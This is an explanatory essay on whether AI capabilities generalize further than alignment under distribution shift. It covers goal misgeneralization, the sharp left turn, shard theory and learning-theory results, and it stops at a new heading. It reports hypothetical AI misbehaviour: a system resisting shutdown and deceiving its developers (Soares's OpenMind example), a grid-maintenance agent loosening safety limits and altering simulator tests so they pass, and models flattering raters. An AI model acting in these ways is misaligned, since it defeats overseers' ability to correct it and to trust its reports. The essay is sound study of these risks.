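# Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment in heuristic-driven AI systems

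## Two predictions about AI systems in unfamiliar situations

AI safety researchers ask whether capabilities generalize further than alignment when a trained AI system operates in conditions unlike those of its training. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as finding its way through a maze or writing a working program. Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what its trainers intended. A system can appear both capable and aligned in training, and researchers disagree about what happens to each trait in unfamiliar situations. One prediction is that the system stays competent but pursues something its trainers did not intend. The other is that it loses its competence along with whatever good values it seemed to have.

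### Distribution shift, general learners and heuristics

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces, as when someone who learned to drive on dry summer roads first drives on ice. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain why a shift can cause trouble for a system that did well in training. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network scores well on the training data. But two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both produce good scores on that data and still produce different behaviour on new data. Which one the network ends up with depends on the built-in biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the random values the parameters started with.

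A system can also cause the shift itself by changing its surroundings, and a very capable one may change them a lot. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, gives the example of humans, who invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control and so created choices that their distant ancestors never faced.

How a system copes with a shift presumably depends on where its competence comes from. A general learner gets its competence from modelling, learning and planning procedures that work across many domains. A visitor driving through a strange city uses such procedures to plan a route from a map and to find another when roadworks block the street. A heuristic-driven system gets its competence from many narrow rules, each useful in the situations that shaped it. A commuter who gets home by turning left at the bakery and right at the church follows rules of this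 sort, which work well as long as the landmarks stay in place.

On an ordinary day, someone watching from the pavement could not tell the two drivers apart. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same point about a closely related distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Outward behaviour does not settle whether a system does this, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

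Real systems may well mix heuristics and planning. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Humans have heuristics but also search and plan. A trained AI system might likewise plan in some tasks and fall back on narrow rules in others. Both predictions could then hold for the same system, on different tasks.

### Two scales of robustness

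Researchers usually measure robustness by how much a system's performance on its assigned task drops outside training, with a smaller drop meaning a more robust system. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes replacing this single measure with two. Capability robustness is how well a system keeps acting competently, towards any goal, under distribution shift. Alignment robustness is the extent to which the system still pursues what its trainers intended under such a shift.

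An imaginary agent from Hubinger and colleagues shows why one scale is too few. The agent trains in mazes where every door happens to be red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes "reach a door" and "reach something red" come to the same thing. Now put the agent in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. Two scales give four possible outcomes:

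| | Alignment holds | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability holds** | The agent goes straight to the blue door | The agent goes straight to a red object |
| **Capability fails** | The agent makes for the blue door and gets lost | The agent makes for a red object and gets lost |

Only the agent that reaches the blue door earns anything. The other three all score 0, so the usual measure treats them as equally bad, although one of them still navigates mazes as well as it ever did. (The two lost agents would be hard to tell apart in practice, since goals are difficult to read off behaviour and an agent blundering into walls shows very little of where it was heading.)

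The agent that goes straight to a red object is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under distribution shift competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah and colleagues use the term, as does *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Reaching red things is a proxy goal, an outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training but can occur without it. The trainers correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching doors, but it still learned to pursue red objects.

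Mikulik was writing about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that are themselves optimizers in the sense above. A mesa-optimizer contains an objective, and one can ask whether that objective is the right one. The alignment scale also applies to a heuristic-driven system, which may contain no objective at all, if "pursues" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting when the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well, and they do not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. A heuristic-driven system has goals in this weaker sense. Mikulik granted that his two scales, unlike the single one, had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities, and he recommended them as an intuitive framing.

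### Why competent failure is usually the greater worry

When capability robustness and alignment robustness are measured separately, more robustness isn't always better, because capability robustness helps only as far as alignment keeps up with it. Mikulik suggested that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused rather than competently pursue the wrong objective, because competence can extend to dealing with human interference. If a system's abilities carry over to situations in which people try to shut it down, it might hinder them. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the danger from an incapable agent is accidents.

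Even a simple scoring system can show the difference. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting them in the wrong one. An agent that follows a partner that visits them in the wrong order gets a large negative score. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the intuition into a formal comparison. A designer has preferences over outcomes, written as a reward function r\*, that are too complex to write down exactly. The agent therefore maximizes an approximation, r̂, and it does so with full knowledge of how its environment works. The paper then sets up two baselines, both scored by the designer's own r\*:

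- V₀ is the best expected score open to a policy that carries no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences.
- V̄ is the best expected score that results when an agent knows the environment and maximizes a reward function that carries no such information.

The first agent knows nothing, while the second knows everything except what it should aim at. In the cases that interest Marklund and colleagues, the second does far worse. In their example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot given an arbitrary function from camera images to reward would rearrange its surroundings into whatever scores highest, and the result may look nothing like the world as people know it. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V†, and the first agent's ignorance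 does not take it below that threshold. They place V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the score in the second case.

Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing periodic simulation tests is more worrying. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent can reduce the count by loosening the limits. It can then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve the outage figures but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

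It is less clear how much this proves about goal misgeneralization. The argument depends on a large gap between V₀ and V̄, and a reader who doubts that the real world has such a gap need not accept the conclusion. The wrong goal here also comes from the designer's imperfect specification, while goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is faultless. This difference matters little once the agent is maximizing the wrong thing. But the agent in the proof picks the best available policy for a fixed objective, and a bundle of heuristics that behaves as if it had a goal might never pursue that goal so far. Marklund and colleagues also show that holding capabilities to the right level can avert catastrophe and even produce valuable outcomes, so moderate competence at a slightly wrong goal need not be a disaster.

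Plain failure can also be severe. A control system that freezes while running a chemical plant can kill people without pursuing any goal. The usual ranking is only a claim that competence at the wrong thing has a worse worst case. One commenter on *2-D Robustness* added that capability failures might go away as systems scale up while alignment failures get worse, which would be another reason to worry more about alignment failures. This forecast is based on the assumption that bigger systems will be more general, which is close to the point in dispute.

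### Two meanings of "generalize further"

The slogan "capabilities generalize further than alignment" has caused much confusion because people in forum exchanges have used it to make two different claims.

One prediction is that skills work in a wider range of environments than traits such as honesty or kindness do. "Skills" here means accurate beliefs, good methods for forming them, and strategies that help with almost any aim.

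The other prediction is that if developers train an AI system with human feedback on a wide variety of tasks, hoping for both general skills and robust alignment, by default they will get only the skills.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose developers produced a thoroughly honest system. Its honesty would apply wherever it had someone to talk to, which is about as wide a range as its arithmetic covers. So the claim about reach looks doubtful, at least for honesty. The example doesn't test the claim about training, because it assumes that developers have already succeeded in making the system honest. Defenders of that claim usually argue that when tasks are varied and hard enough, few simple substitutes for real skill score as well as the skill does, but that many substitutes for honesty, such as telling evaluators what they will believe, might score as well as honesty.

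Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because learning algorithms in a narrow environment tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that fail under distribution shift. Both camps can therefore agree that a narrowly trained system will simply stop working in unfamiliar situations, but they disagree about what varied training produces.

The argument that AI systems will be competent general learners with wrong goals depends on the claim that varied training produces general skills but not equally general values. The best-known version is the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*, where Soares (2022) expects alignment to fail to generalize once capabilities start to work far beyond the training environments. This argument does not require honesty to be inherently narrow. Proponents of the heuristic view doubt that varied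 training produces general skills at all. If it produces only a larger set of narrow rules, capabilities have no advantage over values in generalizing to unfamiliar situations.

Some researchers argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarizes the case made by Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to bring it about. A person with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI system with human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. In the same review, pessimists respond by asking whether the system has those preferences in a form that will last through large changes in its knowledge and options, which is a question about training. The optimists' claim is mostly about how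 widely a system could apply its preferences, so both sides could be right, which would resolve much of the disagreement. An experiment that trains a trait in one setting and looks for it in another mainly bears on the claim about training.

Heuristics can also fail competently. This requires a small-scale version of the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The behaviour a rule triggers must still work in situations where the rule's cue no longer identifies when that behaviour is appropriate. The system doesn't have to be a general learner for this to happen.

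The general-learner view predicts that under distribution shift a system will remain competent while its goals stop matching the intended ones. The heuristic view predicts that competence and values will fail together, because both rest on narrow rules that no longer fit. A third possibility is that a system relying only on heuristics can stay competent at the wrong thing. For example, a commuter who has learned to turn left at a bakery will still drive well after the bakery moves three streets away, but will end up in the wrong part of town.

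## The general-learner view: competence persists and goals do not

People who hold the general-learner view think that feedback from the world keeps correcting an AI system's beliefs and methods but not its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave the best-known short version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. A question such as "what is my environment really like?" has roughly one right answer. A system with a false belief makes bad predictions, which lower its training score, so training corrects the belief. But a system with a wrong goal may still take the right actions in every case that training covers, and then it scores perfectly and training does not correct the goal.

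Yudkowsky also thinks that skill has a fairly simple core, but he sees no such core for alignment. The same methods of modelling and planning work wherever the world is orderly, which is why people could walk on the Moon although nothing in their ancestors' lives resembled space travel. Skill also extends past boundaries that trainers might want it to have, since any method of driving red cars also works for blue ones.

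### The sharp left turn

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, compares good thinking to a well that things slide into from many starting points. A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different training tasks, so they all push it into the well. But it can think superbly in pursuit of almost any goal, and no second well pulls its goal towards the one its developers intended. In a sharp left turn, a system becomes capable enough to master fields like physics and bioengineering without special training in them, but its alignment does not generalize with its capabilities.

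Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in plain English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's skills improve rapidly. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that lesson carries over because it helps with any goal. The training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when deception is useful.

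On this account, growing skill actively damages alignment. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. A system that plans well will keep finding that reason, and only a trained habit keeps it from acting on it. Yudkowsky compares this habit to teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555 after it has learned the general logic of arithmetic from many problems. The system may give that answer reliably on problems like those in training, but the exception conflicts with everything else it knows and will probably break on new ones. The comparison fits shutdown better than kindness, because shutdown interferes with most plans, while being kind is one possible setting of Soares's free parameter and contradicts no principle of good planning.

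### Why general skill is the easier target

The image of a well doesn't explain why real training, with all its errors, should reliably push systems into it. Defenders of the view have tried to explain this by looking at how training goes wrong. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model does at its training task. Engineers never fully know what will lower it, because labels contain errors, simulated environments have bugs, and agents find strategies that nobody thought of.

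Even a badly aimed training process tends to produce some general skill, because general skill lowers almost any loss. If a team wants a model to memorize weather records and accidentally trains it on Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be poor at reciting weather records, but it will know much more than it did before. If a game turns out to be much harder to control than its designers expected, the agent may learn it slowly and still get better at keeping track of a long series of events. Even an agent that cheats has to be clever to fool a good automatic checker.

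The intended values are a much smaller target. An AI system with something like human concern for others, set ten million calculus problems in a row, might spend some of its effort wondering whether the work was worthwhile or what its overseers thought of it. A system with stranger motives and no such distractions would get a slightly lower loss, so training would favour it. Training also rewards agreeableness if human raters mark agreeable answers a little above sincere ones. Yudkowsky points out that raters' mistakes are regular enough to learn, so a system that predicts the ratings perfectly has learned the mistakes as well.

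Training can also penalize good values in the situations graders observe, so the problem goes beyond a failure to generalize. A well-meaning system would sometimes tell its graders things they didn't want to hear, and it might object to some of its tasks. Graders who expected good values to look like cheerful obedience would mark it down. Defenders of this view say the problem grows as training moves towards long tasks that give agents a lot of freedom, because engineers find it harder to foresee which motives will score best there.

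The strength of this argument depends on how strongly training pushes a system away from the intended values, which the argument doesn't estimate. If the system develops decent motives early in training, a very small difference in loss might do little to change them. The claim about skill also applies only where training is varied.

### Mistakes that a system can find for itself

Defenders also argue that a system can correct flaws in its capabilities while it works, without a trainer stepping in. Suppose a quirk in the data teaches a model both a sound general method for calculating logarithms and a spurious rule that the answer nearly always begins with the digit 2. Later the model needs a logarithm for a simulation of a suspension bridge, and the rule gives it the wrong first digit. The result contradicts other figures, or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. Because the model is trying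 to get the simulation right, it looks for the error, traces it to the logarithm and recalculates without the rule.

Suppose that trainers want to teach a model to be nice, but their raters give slightly higher marks to flattery. The model comes to value both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. As with the logarithms, it has learned something sound mixed with something spurious. It may notice the desire for dependence in its own behaviour, but that desire causes no practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, that would show it to be a mistake. The model can only judge the desire by its other desires, and those might lead it to drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into some new trait that its trainers never imagined.

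One reply is that the model might want to have the values its trainers intended, and so have a reason to look for flaws like this one. Defenders accept that, but trainers would first have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to outweigh the model's other desires. Knowledge of human values doesn't solve the problem either. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing presumably knows what people think of those who cultivate dependence in others, but it still needs to act on that knowledge.

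The contrast between skills and values seems right for feedback from the physical world, but people also give feedback on values. People often change their values because friends object or strangers complain. A deployed AI system likewise has users who complain and developers who can retrain it, so its values are subject to outside correction as long as people are watching and able to intervene.

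The logarithm example also assumes that the model notices the inconsistency, tries to fix it and has a sound method to fall back on. A model that had only the rule about the digit 2 would keep giving wrong answers. Self-correction explains why a general learner would stay competent, but it doesn't show that a given AI system is a general learner.

### Whether general intelligence comes in degrees

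Some holders of the view doubt that weaker systems, such as today's, can show much of this. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't.

Ruthenis supports this by comparing general intelligence to Turing-completeness and to probability theory. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so it can imitate any other machine, while one that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot. In probability theory, a few sensible requirements on reasoning under uncertainty determine the rules, so every sound reasoner follows the same ones. General intelligence is supposed to be similar. It is the capacity to model anything, however unfamiliar, and to use the model to pursue a goal. Humans have it, and Ruthenis thinks any mind would need it to cope with a world too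 large to represent in full.

Below the threshold, on this account, systems run on heuristics. Tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1, ask for 3 + vulpnftj, and it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that name used for a variable. Ruthenis explains this by supposing that the model has a ready-made template for arithmetic with a slot for variable names. Above that template sit more abstract ones for solving equations and for mathematics in general, and similar stacks exist for philosophy or physics. The model can fill the slots in endless combinations but cannot build a new template. (Ruthenis was writing in 2023, and his remark that language models' ideas all seemed stale describes the models of that time.)

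So Ruthenis accepts a good part of the heuristic view for systems that have not yet crossed the threshold. Their heuristics make them competent, and trainers can shape those heuristics to make them behave decently too. Suppose that one heuristic steers the system away from plans that harm people by detecting certain familiar forms of harm. Once a general reasoner develops in the system and begins to describe the world in new terms, the heuristic no longer detects the harm. The reasoner might even remove the heuristic, much as a person goes to therapy to get rid of a phobia. The methods that kept the weaker system safe would then have shaped its heuristics when they needed to shape the reasoner. Experiments on a system that had only just become general would have the same weakness, because its old heuristics would still produce most of its behaviour.

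A critic replied to Ruthenis that people had once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all required some core of generality, but that engineers had automated each of them without one. The critic also turned the comparison with Turing-completeness against Ruthenis. Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which some extremely simple machines clear. If general intelligence is like that, AI may have cleared the bar decades ago, and developers have been experimenting on general systems ever since. Ruthenis answered that without a threshold, humans ought to find some animals' plans impossible to understand, but people can always work out what an animal is doing and why. However, one would also expect this if intelligence came in degrees and humans had much more of it than other animals.

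Ruthenis does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, but both also discount evidence from weaker systems. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear only after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers about how aligned they were. Soares said in advance that it would not reassure him if language models answered moral questions as well as other questions. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could systems that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say in advance what those levels were.

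This makes the sharp left turn hard to test with present systems. It also limits what its supporters can claim. If good behaviour in a weaker model is weak evidence about a stronger one, then so is bad behaviour, unless the bad behaviour comes from a mechanism that would still operate after the turn.

### Human evolution as evidence

Since holders of the view set aside so much evidence from AI, they rely heavily on human evolution, the one existing case of general intelligence. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, a standard known as inclusive genetic fitness. Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They can't do either for the sake of fitness, because they can't think about it. Humans can, but those who learn about fitness don't start choosing meals to maximize their number of descendants. Humans also invented condoms, and they would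 object to anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food.

In Yudkowsky's telling, what people wanted diverged from what spread their genes only late in humanity's 50,000-year rise. Farming arrived about 40,000 years in and did not immediately cause the split. Contraception came in a burst of technology near the end. An observer who checked earlier would have found humans still well aligned with natural selection's standard.

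Other defenders use people to illustrate the point about self-correction. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but hinders someone taking a math test, so people learn to calm themselves before tests. The desire for sex no longer serves reproduction as it once did, but few people see that as a fault to fix. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, mentions that people do sometimes change their own drives, as when they take Ozempic because they dislike how their hunger works. But they do so to get other things they want, such as being thinner, not to bring themselves closer to natural selection's standard.

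Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison between human evolution and AI training fails. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps during their lives, but everything they learned is lost when they die, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the mix of traits. Humans largely ended this waste when they began passing on knowledge through culture. Pope attributes the human leap to removing this one enormous inefficiency, which could happen only once. Pope does not think AI training contains another of comparable size, because language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing.

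This difference between evolution and AI training also affects the argument about values. Evolution shaped human behaviour indirectly, by building brains that then learned from pleasure and pain, and those rewards did not refer to fitness. To reproduce that arrangement, an AI developer would have to build, inside the AI, a learning system whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more influence over the result than the developer's own training, and let it run without supervision. Ordinary training adjusts the model directly, and the developer can inspect the results at every stage.

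Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, carries more information into the system than natural selection does. He answers that human evolution is still the only case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and that alignment failed in that case. Critics who set this case aside give more weight to cases where no general intelligence appeared.

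The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a different objection in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought it was quite a leap from explaining the human case to ignoring it, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. In the discussion that followed, a defender of Pope's argument returned to the original essay's example of an imaginary car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. The defender argued that nobody could learn anything from that company's accidents about the safety of other manufacturers' cars, however similar the cars looked, because the causes were entirely different.

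Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a capable mind that wants another, and Pope's argument doesn't rule this out. But it is much weaker evidence about how likely or how sudden the same outcome would be under gradient descent, where the details of the process matter. Some writers dispute even the human case. Byrnes reports arguments by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that humans have so far done well by the standard of natural selection, since people still have children, mostly want them, and might one day spread across the universe.

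### How autonomously the AI learns

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, and offers another. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to be reproductively fit, so she gives them brains that learn and built-in drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa and it works. Then she leaves them alone and comes back today. Ev corresponds to the programmer, a human lifetime of learning to AI training, and the drives to the rewards that programmers choose.

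Ev made sensible choices, but the modern world would still astonish her. Her people kept discovering things and creating new options, such as ice cream, which caused a distribution shift she had not foreseen.

Byrnes breaks the process behind this shift into three parts. People generate new ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those without any fixed end. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new information, because they have a sense of which ideas fit together. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without human help, but it relied on the rules of the game to determine who had won. In Byrnes's view, Pope's argument about culture covers only the first part, since a system can absorb and pass on many ideas without being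 able to select the good ones or build on them.

This lets him explain why the two sides talk past each other. Optimists such as Beren Millidge, who expects alignment to generalize further than capabilities, generally picture an AI system that works alongside people. When they discover something new together, the human can say what they think of it, which gives the AI's values fresh guidance before anything drastic happens. Pessimists picture a system that runs the whole process by itself as its ideas change again and again. Its skills keep up because experiments and consistency checks work in any field, but nothing comparable guides its values. Whether capabilities outrun alignment would then depend largely on how long the AI learns without a person involved.

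Byrnes leans towards pessimism. He judged that the public models of early 2025 did not run the whole process to any significant degree, though he didn't rule out that models would within a year. He expects developers to build such systems eventually, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume that people will stay in the loop just because they are in it now. An autonomous system might apply its inventiveness only to its assigned problems and never to new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor doomed. Developers also have tools that Ev lacked, including tests in closed environments and methods for inspecting a network's internals. He welcomes these but doubts that tests before release can predict what a system will value after years of independent discovery.

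One commenter answered that developers specify what they want in far more detail than Ev did, through everything that models read about human judgement, and that gradual progress would let developers correct each generation of models before the next. Byrnes expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years, so his argument doesn't depend on an overnight leap. But he thinks learning without supervision differs from the familiar kind of progress, in which developers supply a bigger model or better data, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the other.

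The explanation is attractive because it makes the disagreement depend on something people can observe and partly control. It also weakens the slogan, because a very skilled system could keep its alignment if people continued to correct it. The harder problem for this compromise is a system that has already learned to want something else and behaves well because it knows people are checking.

### What regret guarantees promise

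The half of the view that concerns competence has a mathematical counterpart in learning theory. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent obtains and the reward that the best available policy would have obtained. If μ is an environment, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and U is the total reward, then

Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ],

where E stands for the expected value and π′ ranges over all the available policies. A regret guarantee states that for every environment in some class, the agent's regret stays below a certain bound. In a typical guarantee, average regret per step shrinks towards zero as experience grows. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it faces, so this comes close to a precise version of the claim that a general learner copes with the unfamiliar.

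The class of environments has to exclude certain traps. Suppose an agent must permanently choose one of three doors. In one environment, door A gives a reward of 1 a day and door B gives nothing. In the other, these rewards are swapped. Door C gives 0.6 a day in both. The best policy earns 1 a day in either environment, but an agent that can't tell them apart before it chooses will fall short by at least 0.4 a day in one of them, so it can't bring its average regret to zero in both.

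Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, describes agents that can use a hypothesis specifying only a set of environments that includes the true one, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each fully described environment. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy whose worst result within that set is best. With the three doors, it takes door C, which secures 0.6 a day in either environment. Under an infra-Bayesian regret guarantee, if the true environment is in the set, the agent will eventually do about as well as that secure amount. This suits a world too complicated for an agent to describe completely, since the agent can specify the regularities it understands and leave the rest open.

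Guarantees like these give the general-learner view a coherent account of how competence could persist despite a great deal of ignorance. But they apply only to algorithms that satisfy their assumptions, and we can't assume that a trained neural network does. They also hold if the reward U is replaced throughout with any other reward function that meets the same technical conditions, in which case the agent competently pursues something else.

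### What a robust agent must know

Other results show what an agent must have learned if it performs well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent which keeps its regret low under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes what would happen if one part of the environment were changed by an intervention, not just which things tend to occur together. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model must be, and a perfect agent's model is exact.

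The proof recovers the agent's causal model from its choices. In a simplified example, an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, without looking at the sky. Carrying it lowers the agent's utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 4, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain exceeds one in four. Rain falls only on cloudy days. Suppose the agent is told about places with more and more cloudy days, and begins to carry the umbrella when half the days are cloudy. It must think that rain falls on half of cloudy days, since that makes the overall chance of rain one in four. Enough questions of this kind, about enough different shifts, reveal the agent's whole causal model.

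The calculation works only because the penalty for getting soaked was known. If the penalty had been 2.5, the agent should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 0.4, and the same behaviour would mean it thinks rain falls on 80% of cloudy days. The agent's choice depends on both its beliefs and its goal, so its beliefs can be inferred only if the goal is fixed, as it is in the theorem.

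Richens and Everitt extended the approach with David Abel and Alexis Bellot in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Here the agent receives a goal as an instruction and must carry it out over many steps. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals, such as making a certain event happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows the probability it assigns to the event. Agents that can handle longer goals, or that fail less often, must have more accurate world models. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have an accurate one.

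These theorems support persistent competence only for systems that do well across enough shifts. Such a system has learned how its world works and can use that knowledge for other purposes. Someone who thinks that AI systems consist of narrow heuristics can accept both theorems and deny that AI systems meet this condition. The 2024 result also assumes that the agent knows about the shifts, while a system in the real world may have to discover for itself that something has changed.

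Neither theorem establishes which goal a system will have after training. The first assumes a fixed goal, and the second assumes the agent is given one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, address this question in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an agent robustly capable if it chooses an optimal policy for every distribution shift. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. If a robustly capable system learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows no wind, it stops repeating that reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

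Training can still leave the system's goal undetermined. Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity as the case where the training objective U and another objective Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies on every distribution used in training. Suppose that developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who happens to get every one right. The objectives "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then lead to the same answers throughout training, but to different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

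Friedl and colleagues prove a formal result about goal misgeneralization. If a training method might produce any robustly capable agent, and the environment is ambiguous between the objective U and another objective Ũ that leads to very poor results elsewhere by the standard of U, then the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every further example fits both objectives. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, because every robustly capable agent then learns to imitate the engineer's judgements. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about human raters.

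However, the general result shows only that training *may* go wrong, and it concerns methods that are not biased toward any particular robustly capable agent. Real training reaches some solutions more easily than others, and it might produce an agent that says whether the code is correct more easily than one that imitates a particular engineer in detail. Bellot, Richens and Everitt have derived limits on how an agent can behave in new situations, but only for goals that stay correlated with the intended one. To argue that training will probably go wrong, holders of the general-learner view have to rely on the informal argument that training favours whatever motives score slightly better than the intended ones.

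The proof also assumes that competence persists. By the paper's definition, an agent that misgeneralizes a goal must remain robustly capable of pursuing the wrong objective in new situations. A system built from narrow heuristics might fit the training data just as well and then fail to pursue either objective when the situation changes.

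## The heuristic view: competence and values fail together

People who hold the heuristic view think that an AI system's values are as narrow as its skills, so the system becomes incompetent at about the point where it stops behaving well. It would then be unable to carry out a clever plan that its developers didn't want.

### What training can make intelligent

The case for this view starts with a 2018 argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that gradient descent improves a part of a network only when that part affects the training score, so a part that does nothing in training can't suddenly produce intelligent behaviour later.

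Christiano was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad instead of just breaking down. Such a failure takes intelligence, so it must use parts of the model that were already at work in training but do harm under the new conditions.

Christiano illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to be mathematicians. After a few generations of selection, all the humans reliably solve the problems the aliens set. But perhaps the humans do so only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. An alien who could look inside their heads would discover this on any ordinary working day, because the fear is active throughout training. Christiano found this hopeful because developers could look for the causes of a malign failure while a model was processing its normal training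 data.

A forum post, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, turned his argument into the much stronger conjecture that an agent trained on an aligned loss function won't act intelligently in situations too unfamiliar for it to be aligned. This is joint degradation, the prediction that competence and values fail together under distribution shift.

Christiano's premise doesn't imply the conjecture, and he had not meant to assume that AI systems generalize badly. One reply to the post accepted that any working machinery must already operate in training, but rejected the conjecture because the same machinery might serve a different goal in a new setting. For example, the intelligence that the aliens' mathematicians developed by solving problems would also help them escape. The heuristic view needs further premises about the parts of a network to conclude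 that competence and values degrade together.

### Values that depend on context

The argument takes its premise about values from shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner. They think human values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how one might form. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile. After enough such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which affects their decisions in similar situations.

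The theory also covers artificial networks. According to *Shard Theory*, an online reference entry, reward strengthens the circuits behind a shard and makes the shard more likely to trigger again on similar inputs, but it might not trigger at all on very different ones. In a podcast interview about the theory, Pope was asked whether superhuman AI would coherently optimize a single objective or have a "mishmash of contextually activated desires" (AXRP, 2023). Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, also supports the second possibility.

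Shards are more flexible than reflexes, though. In one of Turner and Pope's examples, a juice shard adds weight to plans that the person expects to lead to juice. Someone in an unfamiliar kitchen can still work out that the fridge might contain juice, so the shard works there because the person's model of the world still applies. Values could be really narrow only if the knowledge and planning they draw on were narrow too.

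The human case also gives mixed support. People who move to another continent usually still care about their friends. One critic of shard theory thought that people stay cooperative largely because others respond to how they behave, and doubted that this would carry over to much more powerful beings. The reply was that the reward events themselves are what matter, and developers can choose those for an AI system. That may be a good reason to expect developers to succeed in shaping values, but it doesn't show how far those values will generalize.

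### Search on a fixed budget

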